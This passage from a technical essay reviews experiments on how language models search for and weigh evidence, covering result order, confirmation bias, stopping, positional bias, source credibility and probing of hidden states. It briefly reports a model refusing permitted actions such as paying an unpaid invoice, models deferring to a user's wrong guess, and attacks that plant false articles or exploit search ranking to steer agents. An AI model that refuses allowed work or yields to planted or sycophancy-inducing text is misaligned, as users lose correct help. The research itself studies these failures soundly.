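In the warehouse case, someone gave the model all three reports. If it had to find them itself, it might search for "electrical fault" and find report A, on the melted wiring, but miss report B, in which a neighbour recalls that the power was off. Report A has a Bayes factor of 4, so a model that started at 0.50 should answer 0.80. That answer fits what the model read, but it's too high because the three reports together justify only 0.67. Checking the size of the update against report A wouldn't reveal the problem, and fixing it would take a different search rather than more reasoning about report A.

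Xiao and Yu ran their search experiments in 1,000 small fictional worlds so they could see where such losses occur. The names are invented, so a model can't answer from its training. Each world has 19 to 29 documents, typically 17 or 18 words long, and the program that generated them records which answer each one supports. The ten models had a keyword search that returns up to three results, each with a title and a nine-word snippet, and a tool that opens one document in full. For every trial, Xiao and Yu logged the queries, the documents that appeared in the results, the documents the model opened and its final answer.

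### The order of the results

In the first experiment, the first page of results always contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one irrelevant document. Xiao and Yu swapped the positions of the two supporting documents and changed nothing else. Models had three tool calls in total. The order effect is how much the share of trials with the wrong answer rose when the document supporting that answer came first.

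| Model | Order effect when searching | Order effect with all evidence supplied | Trials with no choice when searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | +66.0 points | +0.5 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +45.5 | 0.0 | 8% |
| Qwen3-Next | +34.5 | +7.5 | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +33.0 | −1.0 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +26.0 | 0.0 | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +21.3 | +0.5 | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +16.5 | 0.0 | 67% |
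| Claude Sonnet 5 | +15.0 | 0.0 | 14% |
| GLM-5 | +7.6 | 0.0 | 89% |

The tenth model, Claude Fable 5, returned so many empty responses that even the direction of its effect is unclear. GLM-5 has the smallest effect in the table, but it named a candidate in only about one in nine trials, which limited how large its effect could be.

The order effect nearly disappeared when the models received all the evidence in the prompt, with Qwen3-Next the only clear exception. This doesn't prove that searching makes a model more sensitive to order, because some of the effect could come from having less evidence. The prompt contained five relevant documents in full, whereas the first page of search results showed snippets of two, and reading the prompt used no tool calls.

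Judging from the logs, document order seems to have misled the models in different ways. When the wrong document came first, Claude Opus 5 often didn't open the right one, and it gave the wrong answer in 43% of those trials. It never gave the wrong answer in the 58 trials where it opened the right document. MiniMax M2.5 opened the right document in 181 of 200 trials and gave the wrong answer in 66% of them. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the trials were grouped by what the models chose to open.

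Models show a similar weakness with larger collections. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) asked older OpenAI models questions about four invented worlds, described in 15,476 articles in total. Adding one plausible false article at the top of the first search results lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%. The true articles were still available and the models could use their tools up to 100 times, but the models rarely searched further when sources conflicted. The experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from the false article's position, because the comparison condition left the article out instead of ranking it lower.

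*CAVEAT* (2026) reports the same habit in shopping agents, which often bought a product after comparing only a few visible options. Stopping early is sensible if the first results are a fair sample, but a shop that controls the ranking can exploit it. The agents often stated that they had searched enough in both successful and failed runs, so such statements are poor evidence that a search was thorough.

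### The Stellenbrook Symposium, step by step

One of Xiao and Yu's worlds asks who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. The right answer is Ines Ashdown and the wrong candidate is Maren Morrow. Of the 20 documents, three support Ashdown, two support Morrow and 15 are irrelevant. This is what Claude Haiku 4.5 did when the document supporting Morrow came first:

| Step | What the log records | What an investigator can conclude |
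|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model searches for "Stellenbrook Symposium 2003 director". The results are the symposium's bulletin ("directed by Maren ..."), a set of recollections ("directed by Ines ...") and a page about someone called Maren Marek | Evidence for both candidates has surfaced, and the snippets already show their first names |
| 2 | It opens the bulletin, which names Morrow | It started with the top result |
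| 3 | It opens the recollections, which name Ashdown | It has read the evidence against Morrow and has no tool calls left |
| 4 | It answers that the sources conflict, and names both people | It used both documents but made no choice |

The model responded reasonably to what it had read, although a score based only on answers would count the result as a failure. Suppose the documents are independent and each has a Bayes factor of *b* for the person it names. The two documents the model opened cancel out, because b/b = 1. All five together give b³/b² = b in favour of Ashdown. If *b* is 3 and the two candidates are equally likely at the start, the full collection justifies a 75% probability for Ashdown, while the opened documents justify 50%. The model did not find the other three documents because it was limited to three tool calls.

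If the model had stopped after step 2 and answered "Morrow", the log would show that the evidence for Ashdown had surfaced but was not opened. That would not mean that the model knew nothing of it, because the snippet had shown the name Ines. Xiao and Yu give the same warning about all their figures for opening. Snippets can also mislead. Here they cut off the surnames, so the page about Maren Marek could look like further support for Maren Morrow.

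### Continuing down a dead end

In another experiment, the models had to follow a chain of four documents to the answer. Before the models started, Xiao and Yu added ten earlier searches to the conversation, all leading down a false trail. They then checked whether any of the model's own searches returned mainly documents from the trail that led to the answer. A long history might hinder a model whatever it contains, so they also ran a control condition with ten searches of the same length and format about irrelevant documents.

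Qwen3-Next found the productive trail in 100% of trials with no history, 87% with the neutral history and 23.5% with the dead-end history. The length of the history accounts for 13 percentage points of the drop and its content for the other 63.5. Two dead-end searches were enough to cause a large drop. The content of the history lowered the rate by 3.6 to 17.4 points for seven of the eight other models tested and made no difference for MiniMax M2.5.

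Xiao and Yu call this a sunk-cost test, after people's reluctance to abandon something they have put effort into. But describing the same searches as another assistant's work made no detectable difference. It seems more likely that the models' next queries resembled the ones already in their context.

### Three places where a wrong guess did damage

The third experiment is the one in which a user adds a wrong guess to the question and asks the model to check it. Each world has three documents for each candidate. Records from the time name the right person, and later records name the wrong one. Three models lost accuracy at different points:

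| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen3-Next | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-evidence surfaced, without and with the guess | 76% → 20.5% | 75.5% → 66% | 75.5% → 75% |
| Counter-evidence opened | 75.5% → 20.5% | 58% → 25.5% | 74.5% → 67.5% |
| Wrong candidate chosen after opening it | 19% → 12% | 2% → 6% | 23% → 45% |
| Fall in accuracy | 43.5 points | 34 points | 21.5 points |

Luna's loss occurred during the search. The name the user guessed appeared in 79% of its queries, up from 14% without the guess. The search tool ranks documents by matching words, so these queries mostly returned documents that supported the guess. A search engine that matched meaning might have returned the opposing documents anyway. Luna may have been looking for confirmation or may have copied a name from the question, and Xiao and Yu say they can't tell which. Its accuracy rose by 30.5 points when the user's guess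 was right, which fits either explanation.

Qwen3-Next usually found the counter-evidence but opened it much less often, possibly because it skipped results based on their snippets. MiniMax opened the counter-evidence in most trials and still chose the wrong candidate in 45% of those, so most of its lost accuracy came after opening. The 45% includes any wrong answer that mentions the wrong candidate's full name, so it slightly overstates how often MiniMax chose that candidate.

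Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 showed no detectable loss of accuracy. In the models that did lose accuracy, the cause could be confirmation bias, trust in the user or sycophancy. Asking the models to state their own guess had smaller and less consistent effects, but those guesses weren't always wrong, so the comparison doesn't show which cause is responsible.

### Why opening more documents can lower accuracy

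Xiao and Yu told the models to search for evidence against their leading answer. The table shows how this changed results in trials with a wrong guess.

| Model | Change in opening counter-evidence | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 points | +40.0 points |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 |

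Telling the models to open at least one source for each candidate lowered MiniMax's accuracy by 12.5 points, although the model opened counter-evidence slightly more often.

The design suggests a reason MiniMax got worse, though the experiment doesn't establish it. If a model's leading answer is already right, following the first instruction means looking for support for the wrong one. The worlds contain as many documents for the wrong candidate as for the right one, so reading more documents doesn't help unless the model gives more weight to the records from the time. MiniMax was already bad at this. When the user offered no guess, it chose the wrong candidate in 23% of the trials where it opened counter-evidence. The extra opening probably isn't the whole explanation, since the opening rate rose by only 7 points while accuracy fell by 10.5. The instruction may also have changed how MiniMax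 judged documents it would have opened anyway. Something like this must have happened in GLM-5, but for the better, because its accuracy rose by 30 points with almost no change in what it opened.

### Choosing tests that a guess can fail

A query tests a guess, and a model can choose tests that its guess is almost certain to pass. The psychologist Peter Wason demonstrated this in people in 1960. He told participants that 2-4-6 fit a hidden rule and had them propose other triples to work out the rule. Someone who suspects "numbers that go up by two" might try 8-10-12 and 20-22-24, and hear "yes" both times. The rule was any three increasing numbers, so trying 1-2-10, which breaks the suspected rule, would also get a "yes" and immediately refute the guess.

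Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, adapted this game for language models, with 80 games of up to 45 rounds. In each round the model states its current guess and then tests a triple. Their measure of confirmation bias is

I:C = tests that contradict the current guess / tests that fit it

A ratio of 0.25 means a model tested four triples that fit its guess for every one that didn't. The eleven models, counting versions with and without lengthy reasoning separately, had ratios between 0.14 and 0.72, so all of them mostly tested triples that fit their guess. They found the rule in 6% to 73% of games, and models with higher ratios tended to find it more often.

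The researchers then tried two remedies from experiments on people. In the first, they told the model to pick a property of its last triple and test a triple with the opposite property. In the second, they told it to look for two complementary rules, called DAX and MED, so that a negative result on one counts as a positive result on the other. Jhaveri and colleagues report that these instructions raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Their results for individual models show that those averages cover only the six models that reasoned at length. For the five that didn't, the average was 19% with neither remedy, 25% with the first and 13% with the second.

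The ratio is only a rough measure of how well a model chooses its tests. Letting Qwen3-32B reason at length raised its success rate from 33% to 41%, but its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Jhaveri and colleagues also mention an older objection that a test that fits the guess can still refute it if the true rule is narrower. If someone suspects "increasing numbers" and the rule is "increasing even numbers", 1-2-3 fits the guess but gets a "no". They kept Wason's measure because their hidden rules are mostly broad.

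The same objection applies to searching. A query that contains a suspect's name can be a fair test, because it would find a report clearing that person. It was a poor test in Xiao and Yu's worlds, where the documents for the two candidates use different vocabularies.

Jhaveri and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on tests it had proposed under the first remedy. It then did better without the instruction, both in this game and in one about which objects switch on a machine. It solved 60% of competition maths problems within five retries, up from 33%. Maths problems don't involve choosing between pieces of evidence, so it may have improved there because it became more likely to abandon a failed approach. A more direct way to choose tests is to calculate how much each would reduce the model's uncertainty. In EDB-Bio, this worked better than letting models pick.

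### Noticing that a fact is missing

*SciExplore* (2026) describes an agent that searched for mutations in the RNLS gene linked to amyloid deposits in the brain. It saw no direct match on the first page of results, concluded that no such evidence existed and stopped. Finding no match is evidence of absence only to the extent that the query would have found the evidence if it existed. If the query would have succeeded 30% of the time, finding no match has a Bayes factor of 1/0.7 in favour of absence, or about 1.5 dB, which is weak enough that the agent had reason to try another query.

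*EpiSEM-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a more controlled test. It contains 300 pairs of tasks in which an action is allowed in one version and prohibited in the other. In one pair, a user asks the agent to pay a supplier $42,800. The approver's limit is $50,000 in the first version and $30,000 in the second. The agent can't find the limit with its ordinary tools, but an audit tool returns it on request. To succeed on a pair, an agent must request the missing fact in both versions, then take the action where it is allowed and refuse where it is prohibited.

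DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored highest of the ten models, with 58.4%. GPT-6-Luna scored 30.5% and GLM-4.7-Flash 0%. In the prohibited versions, GLM-4.7-Flash asked for the missing fact only 1.7% of the time and acted without it 74.7% of the time. GPT-6-Luna, by contrast, often refused actions that were allowed. In one task, it found that an invoice was unpaid but still didn't pay it.

A correct action doesn't show that the agent had the evidence for it. When the audit tool was unavailable and the $42,800 payment happened to be allowed, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made the payment without knowing the limit. The results with the audit tool probably overstate how well the models would do in ordinary searching, because one request returns every missing fact and the tool's presence may itself suggest that something is missing.

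### Knowing when to stop

Liu and colleagues set out the standard rule for stopping. An agent should make another search only if

expected value of deciding after the search − value of deciding now > cost of the search

Models depart from this rule in both directions. Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, had a language model label the evidence at each step of 28,493 runs as clear or unclear and as sufficient or insufficient. In 63.1% of its runs, Qwen2.5-7B, an older small model, answered without finding evidence that was both clear and sufficient. Versions trained to search by reinforcement learning did so in 35.3% of theirs. The trained versions were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with such evidence and 8.4% of the time when they answered without it. Refining a query or following up on a result led to better evidence fairly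 quickly, while repeating a query hardly helped.

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite failure, in which agents keep searching after judging the results useless. The researchers gave seven agents a search tool that returned only irrelevant paragraphs, and asked them about each result in a separate copy of the conversation. The agents called the results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on one question out of 284. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 of the 284 right.

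An agent that eventually stops may be responding to the useless results or just to the number of steps. To tell which, Zhang, Wan and colleagues compared runs at the same step:

Δ = P(answer, if every result so far was useless) − P(answer, if the latest was useless but an earlier one was useful)

Δ is positive for an agent that gives up because useless results pile up, and zero for one that decides by the number of steps taken. It was between −0.11 and −0.02 for the four open models. A negative value can be sensible, because an agent with one useful result has more to base an answer on. A separate analysis of the three smaller models allowed for this and found that each further useless result changed the chance of answering by only −0.02 to −0.01. When the researchers told these three models their step limit, the models answered on the last step, and doubling the limit moved the answers to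 the new last step. Software that forced the agents to answer after five useless results raised Δ to between 0.33 and 0.37.

### What to log

The number of searches a model makes is a poor guide to whether it found the evidence. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu and Zhu (2026) ran six agents on 830 difficult questions, using a fixed collection in which people had marked the documents that contain the answers. The weakest agent typically made 33 searches per question, and the strongest made 14. On questions where some agents found a marked document and others didn't, those that found one were right 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others.

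Liu and Zhu divide errors into retrieval gaps, where no marked document appeared in the results, and utilization gaps, where at least one did. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had almost the same accuracy (69.2% and 68.6%), but utilization gaps made up 52% of Kimi's errors, while most of DeepSeek's were retrieval gaps. Better queries would therefore help DeepSeek more.

These categories are broad enough that an error counts as a utilization gap even if the agent found only one of several documents it needed, or gave the right answer in a format that the grader rejected. The breakdown also depends on whether unfinished runs are counted. Without them, utilization gaps make up about 76% of Kimi's errors.

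To make this kind of diagnosis, an investigator needs a record of:

1. The documents that bear on the question, labelled before the run. Otherwise nobody can tell what the model missed. On the open web a complete list is impossible, so Liu and Zhu had a language model judge whether the facts found were sufficient.
2. Every query and every result it returned, in order, with the snippets.
3. Every document the model opened, with the text it actually received.
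4. The decision the model faced before each step, its belief before and after, and what it expected to learn. Liu and colleagues recommend recording the purpose of each step, because a list of tool calls doesn't show it.
5. The number of steps left, and whether the run ended with an answer, at the limit or in an error.

| What the log shows | Probable point of loss | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The document never surfaced | The query or the search tool | Run a neutral query, then put the document in the prompt |
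| It surfaced but the model didn't open it | The choice of what to open | Swap the order of the results and hide the snippets |
| The model opened it and still answered wrongly | Registration or use | Remove or alter the document and compare the answers |
| The model called its evidence insufficient and answered anyway | The decision to stop | Change the limit on steps and see whether the stopping point moves |

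Putting a missed document in the prompt is the most useful of these tests. If the model now answers correctly over repeated runs, it probably made the error because it hadn't obtained the document. If it still answers wrongly, a better search wouldn't have been enough. Some errors will remain even when the model has the right documents. GPT-4o still got about one question in eight wrong when Liu and Zhu gave it the marked documents directly.

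## What gets weight once everything is in the prompt

Even when the prompt contains all the relevant evidence, a passage can influence the model more or less than its content justifies, depending on its position, the surrounding text, who is said to have written it, and whether it agrees with what the model learned in training. Researchers isolate one of these factors by changing it while keeping the evidence the same.

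### Position and length

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) ran the standard test of position in *Lost in the Middle*. They gave each model 2,655 real Google queries, each with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, and varied the position of the one passage that contained the answer. Models generally did best when that passage came first (primacy) or last (recency), and worst when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo got 88.3% of the questions right when it saw only the right passage and 56.1% when it saw no passages. When the right passage was in the worst positions among 20 or 30, the model did worse than it had with no passages.

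Some later studies with much longer prompts didn't find this U-shape. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, offer an explanation based on how much of the context window, the most text a model can take in at once, the prompt fills. The dip in the middle was clearest when the prompt took up no more than half the window. In fuller prompts, the advantage of the beginning faded but the advantage of the end remained, so passages closer to the end had more effect. They also paired each reasoning question with a simpler one that asked for a fact it depended on. When a model could answer the simpler question, position made little difference to its reasoning, which suggests that position mattered mostly because models failed to find the passage.

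The best models can now find a single fact much more easily. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash answered every question that needed one piece of evidence from a text of a million characters. GPT-5 got 94% right and GPT-4.1 got 81%. Even strong models lost more accuracy when they had to combine several pieces. Length may not be the main difficulty in such tasks, since GPT-5.6 Luna scored only 38–44% on the graph problems in *GraphNIAH* (2026) whether the prompt had 200,000 tokens or 922,000.

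But *General Decision Models* (2026) still reports the U-shape for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, in prompts of just 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. Other tasks produce different shapes. In *Lost at the End* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that also handles images, read ten retrieved passages. Its accuracy was 45.2% when the right passage came first, 32.3% when it was in the middle and 28.6% when it came last.

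*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared older and newer models from four developers. Each model was given a school maths problem at the end or in the middle of a prompt full of other maths problems, some with worked solutions and some without. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the problem moved from the end to the middle.

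| Older → newer model | Among solved problems, 64,000 tokens | Among unsolved problems, 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash → MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −88 → −32 | −76 → −56 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX → GLM-5.1 | −34 → +2 | −26 → −36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 → DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 → −4 | −14 → −32 |
| Kimi k2.5 → Kimi-K2.6 | −6 → +2 | −54 → −20 |

The newer models mostly do well when the surrounding problems are solved, but all of them still lose accuracy when those problems are unsolved. Each figure is based on 50 problems per position, so differences of ten points may be chance. The test also varies the position of the question, not of a piece of evidence, and a model may answer one of the surrounding unsolved problems instead. When the question was in the middle, 76% of the older models' wrong answers matched the answer to a surrounding problem, compared with 22% when it was at the end. These results are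 therefore weak evidence that a model would overlook a report in the middle of a case file.

The wording of the question can matter more than the position of the evidence. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B correctly answered about nine in ten questions about an item 128,000 tokens back if the question repeated a distinctive word from the passage. When the question only described the item, the models tested almost never answered correctly at that distance, although they usually did at a thousand tokens. Asked about "the pet", they didn't find a distant passage about "the cat". In a long file on the warehouse fire, a model asked about an electrical fault might similarly miss the neighbour's recollection that the power was off.

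### Before or after the evidence

The position of the question also matters, because a token can draw only on the tokens before it. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) reports that accuracy on multiple-choice questions was over 14 points higher when the passage came before the question and options than when it came after them. When the researchers blocked attention from the options to the passage in the passage-first order, accuracy fell by an average of 26.8 points. In the passage-last order, repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy by 8.2 points.

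Repeating the question on both sides of the evidence doesn't always remove position bias, and can even create it. Repetition made the models tested by Liu, Lin and colleagues almost perfect at looking up a value by its key, but barely changed the U-shape with Wikipedia passages. *Mixing Matters* (2026) tested state-space models, which carry a running state through the text instead of looking back at every token. On 200 exploratory questions, repeating the question created a ten-point advantage for the beginning of the prompt.

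People can also favour the first or the last evidence they hear, apparently depending on whether they form a judgment as they go or only at the end. Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths (2026), in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, found that the timing of the question affects many models differently from people. They also found that newer models have stronger position biases than their predecessors, so getting better at finding facts evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will weigh them evenly. These biases don't show up in every task, since Igoe and colleagues detected no order effect when GPT-5.6 Sol read ten biology results.

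### Text that looks relevant

In Liu and colleagues' design, one passage has the answer and the others don't. Real search results are messier. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, measured how misleading each irrelevant passage was by showing it to a model alone and telling the model to decline if the passage didn't contain the answer:

distracting effect = 1 − P(the model declines)

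Passages above 0.8 on this measure counted as hard distractors, and those below 0.2 as weak ones. With four weak distractors, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B ranged from 79.0% to 82.7% depending on the position of the correct passage. Putting a hard distractor in the last position lowered accuracy to between 71.5% and 73.2%. Changing the content of one other passage thus affected accuracy about twice as much as moving the correct one. Hard distractors were more distracting at the beginning or end than in the middle.

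This explains why rearranging real search results helped little. Search tools ranked both the right passages and the hard distractors near the top, so moving the top results into favoured positions gave both more weight. The better search tools returned at least one hard distractor in the first ten results for more than 60% of queries. With five results, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy was between 74.3% and 75.5% under every arrangement, including a random one.

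Many individual answers can change even when the average stays the same. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had three older models choose between two options, then swapped the order. The choice depended on the order in 30% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 56% for Llama-3.3-70B and 66% for Qwen2.5-72B. Some of these pairs may have been close to a tie, where even a tiny bias would reverse the choice, so asking for a probability under each order would be more informative. Still, position may explain why a model reached a particular conclusion, even if its effects cancel out over 500 questions.

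A model can also find the right evidence and misuse it. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 cited the correct record in every condition but sometimes took the wrong answer from it when distractors were nearby, so checking only its citations would have missed these errors.

Blocking the influence of irrelevant text is difficult because useful text seems to affect the answer by much the same route. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) studies how a sentence such as "Computers are useful" can interfere with an unrelated answer. The researchers ran the model without the extra text and recorded what the attention heads in a block of middle layers contributed at the end of the prompt. They then substituted those contributions into the run with the extra text. This reduced the interference but also removed 45–87% of the benefit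 that a helpful sentence gave to the right answer.

### Who makes the claim

The same claim deserves more weight when it comes from a more reliable source. If a source is right 95% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, its assertion has a Bayes factor of 19 (12.8 dB). If it is right only 60% of the time, the Bayes factor is 1.5 (1.8 dB). Changing only the name at the top of the document from one source to the other should therefore change the model's update by 11 dB.

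*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) varied the source of claims that contradicted facts the models knew. One prompt cites Encyclopedia Britannica for the claim that Fiat made the Infiniti QX, which Nissan makes. In another condition, the source is an anonymous Reddit post.

They let the models reason, then decoded the models' hidden states by copying each one into a separate prompt that makes the model describe what it represents. They checked whether the true or the false answer appeared in the description. After repeating this over many layers and positions, they subtracted the share of states that yielded the false answer from the share that yielded the true one. A positive score means that more states yielded the true answer than the false one.

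| What the prompt adds to the question | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral mention of the false answer | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false claim, from an unreliable source | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false claim, with no source | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The false claim, from a reliable source | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The false claim, and an instruction to trust the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

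Both models gave the reliable source more weight than the unreliable one, as they should. But a claim with no source had almost as much effect as one from a reliable source, so a reliable source seems to add hardly anything, and an unreliable one seems to reduce the effect a little. The difference between the two sources was small compared with the difference between stating the false answer and merely mentioning it. These scores aren't probabilities, so we can't compare them with the 11 dB in the example above.

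The score also may not measure belief. A model that writes "the user says it was Fiat, but that's wrong" has Fiat in its hidden states too. Averaging over the whole text should reduce this problem, and the score did follow the models' final answers. When Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues steered the models toward the answer they hadn't chosen, the balance between the two answers moved in the intended direction in 67–85% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. But they counted any such movement as a success, even if the model still gave its original answer.

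Style is harder to isolate, because rewording a claim often changes its content. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), one model tried to persuade another over ten rounds using one of five techniques, such as providing facts or appealing to empathy. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 61–73% of cases, depending on the technique, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 15–29%. But an appeal to empathy contains different arguments from a list of facts, so these ranges don't measure the effect of style alone. A cleaner test would change only the tone and keep the facts and source the same.

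### What the model already knows

A document may also contradict what a model learned in training. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim et al., 2025) tested 11 models, from GPT-2 XL to GPT-4.1, with texts that supported the right answer, contradicted it or were irrelevant. A model scored a point for following a supporting or contradicting text, or for keeping its original answer when the text was irrelevant.

Larger models generally did better with Wikipedia passages and fact-checking evidence, but tended to do worse with single sentences that contradicted well-known facts. Hagström and colleagues suggest that one sentence alone is too little to outweigh what a large model has learned, and cite 2024 work by Xie and colleagues that found larger models more "stubborn". Across models, a higher probability for the original answer was associated with following a contradicting sentence less (a correlation of −0.44)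 and ignoring an irrelevant one more successfully (+0.35).

Seven methods for changing how much models rely on the prompt all faced a tradeoff between following relevant passages and ignoring irrelevant ones, and none was best at both. On questions with Wikipedia passages, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and extra training followed relevant passages 74% of the time but ignored irrelevant ones only 46% of the time. A smaller Qwen model that checked relevance in a separate step followed relevant passages 59% of the time and ignored irrelevant ones 73% of the time. Several methods scored nearly perfectly on the single-sentence contradictions but didn't improve comparably on realistic documents, so a test with only artificial contradictions would have overrated them. The benchmark didn't include models that reason at length, which might handle this tradeoff better.

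The scoring rewards a model for accepting a false statement, which isn't always what we want. Whether resistance is reasonable depends on how sure the model should have been beforehand and how good the source is. If a model considers a yes-or-no claim 99.9% likely, and the prompt includes a document in which a source that is right 95% of the time says the claim is false, the odds should fall by a factor of 19 (95/5), from 999 to about 53. The model should still be 98.1% sure. If it had started at 80%, the same document should lower its belief to 17%.

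A model is therefore right to keep its answer in the first case, but it neglects evidence if it does so in the second. Even in the first case, the probability it assigns to its answer should fall by 12.8 dB, and a test that records only the final answer can't detect that change. The calculation also assumes that the initial 99.9% is justified. An investigator can check this by measuring how often the model is right about similar facts when it reports 99.9% confidence. Initial confidence should be lower for facts that change, such as who runs a company, because the document may be newer than the model's training data.

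### Drift from ordinary reading

A model's belief can change even when nobody presents evidence on the question. Geng and colleagues asked models to support or oppose 51 political statements, gave them up to 80,000 words of political writing to read, and asked again. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 18.4% and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. The answers moved toward the political side of the text. Some of these changes may be chance, since a before-and-after comparison doesn't show how many answers would have changed after neutral text of the same length. But the consistent direction suggests that the reading had an effect.

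Changes were smaller when the models did their own research (only 1.7% for GPT-5), perhaps because the research software kept short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books. The models' choices in practical tasks also changed, but not always by the same amount. GPT-5 changed 9.9% of those choices after doing research.

Geng and colleagues tested whether particular arguments were responsible by blanking out the 10 to 200 sentences closest in meaning to each political topic. Given a selection of conservative texts, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers with the full text and 83–90% with those sentences removed. They conclude that the broader framing of the text, rather than specific information, drives the change. However, showing Grok 4 only the selected sentences changed 77% of its answers with ten sentences and up to 90% with more. The selected sentences and the rest of the text could each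 be enough to change the answers, in which case removing either would make little difference.

This kind of drift can be rational, since a book can contain good arguments that bear on many questions. But it is a problem for an investigator who adds a report at the end of a long conversation and attributes the whole change in belief to that report.

### Matched tests

Suppose the three warehouse reports are part of a file with forty pages of insurance documents. To measure how position affects report B, the neighbour's recollection, the investigator places it at several points *p* in the file. At each point, they also run a copy with neutral text of the same length in its place:

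effect at p = log-odds with B at p − log-odds with neutral text at p

The effect should be −3 dB at every position. If it is −3 dB at the end and zero in the middle, the model neglects B because of its position. Subtracting the neutral version removes changes caused by the file's length.

The other influences need their own pairs:

| Test | Change | Keep the same | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
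| Move the question | Ask before the file, after it, or both | The file | No change |
| Replace a look-alike | Swap a report on wiring in another building for a page on roof tiles | Length and position | No change |
| Swap the source | Credit the recollection to a neighbour or to the power company | The wording and details | A larger fall for the better source |
| Swap the tone | Make the recollection blunt or hesitant | The facts, the source and how sure the source is | No change |
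| Replace names | Use an invented company and town | Every relevant detail | No change, unless the model knew something about the real ones |

The last test shows whether trained knowledge is involved. If the model follows the reports about an invented company but not about a real one, it is probably relying on something it learned about the real company. Asking about the real fire with no reports in the prompt would show how strong that prior belief is. However, a model may treat an obviously fictional case as a puzzle and follow the text more literally than it would in practice. Names that sound ordinary but belong to no known company reduce that risk.

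Some of these tests should also be combined, since Cuconasu and colleagues found that a hard distractor did more damage in some positions than in others. Three positions, two sources and two sets of names make twelve versions of the file. By running each version twenty times, the investigator could see whether the power company's record still has more effect than the neighbour's recollection when both are in the middle.

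## Probing hidden states for evidence the model registered

Suppose report B, the neighbour's recollection that the power was off, lowers the model's estimate when it comes at the end of the file but not when it comes in the middle. The model may not have registered the report when it was in the middle, or it may have registered it and not used it. Its answer is the same either way, so the investigator has to look at the hidden states to tell which happened, and that requires an open-weight model or the developer's help.

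### How to train and check a probe

The usual tool is a linear probe. To find out whether the model registered that the power was off, the investigator could:

1. Write a thousand case files about different buildings, each in two versions. In one version a neighbour recalls that the power was off, and in the other that it was on.
2. Run the model on every file and save its hidden state at one layer and one token.
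3. Fit a classifier on half of the files, without changing the language model. The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state *h* by a weight, adds the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability:

P(power off) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

4. Test the probe on the other half. Both versions of a file must go in the same half, or the probe could benefit from having seen a near-copy of the test file.

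The meaning of a probe's success depends on the token probed. A probe can succeed trivially at the word "off", because the hidden state there starts out as a vector for that word. It can succeed at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, only if attention has brought the information there.

A hidden state has thousands of numbers, so a probe can easily fit chance patterns. Researchers therefore train a second probe on shuffled labels, choose the layer using data they leave out of the final test, and check whether the probe still works when the wording changes. If they then remove the probe's direction from the hidden state or shift the state along it, they do the same with random directions for comparison.

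A failed linear probe is weak evidence that the information is missing. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, to multiple-choice questions. A linear probe got 32% right, but an attention probe, which learns which tokens to read from, got 88%. An attention probe trained on random labels got 28%. The paper takes this low score as a sign that its probes read the answer rather than compute it. But a probe trained on random labels can't learn the answers, however powerful it is, so this control mainly rules out mistakes in the test.

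Even a probe that passes every control shows only that the information is recoverable. The model may never use it.

### Wrong answers with the right word still readable

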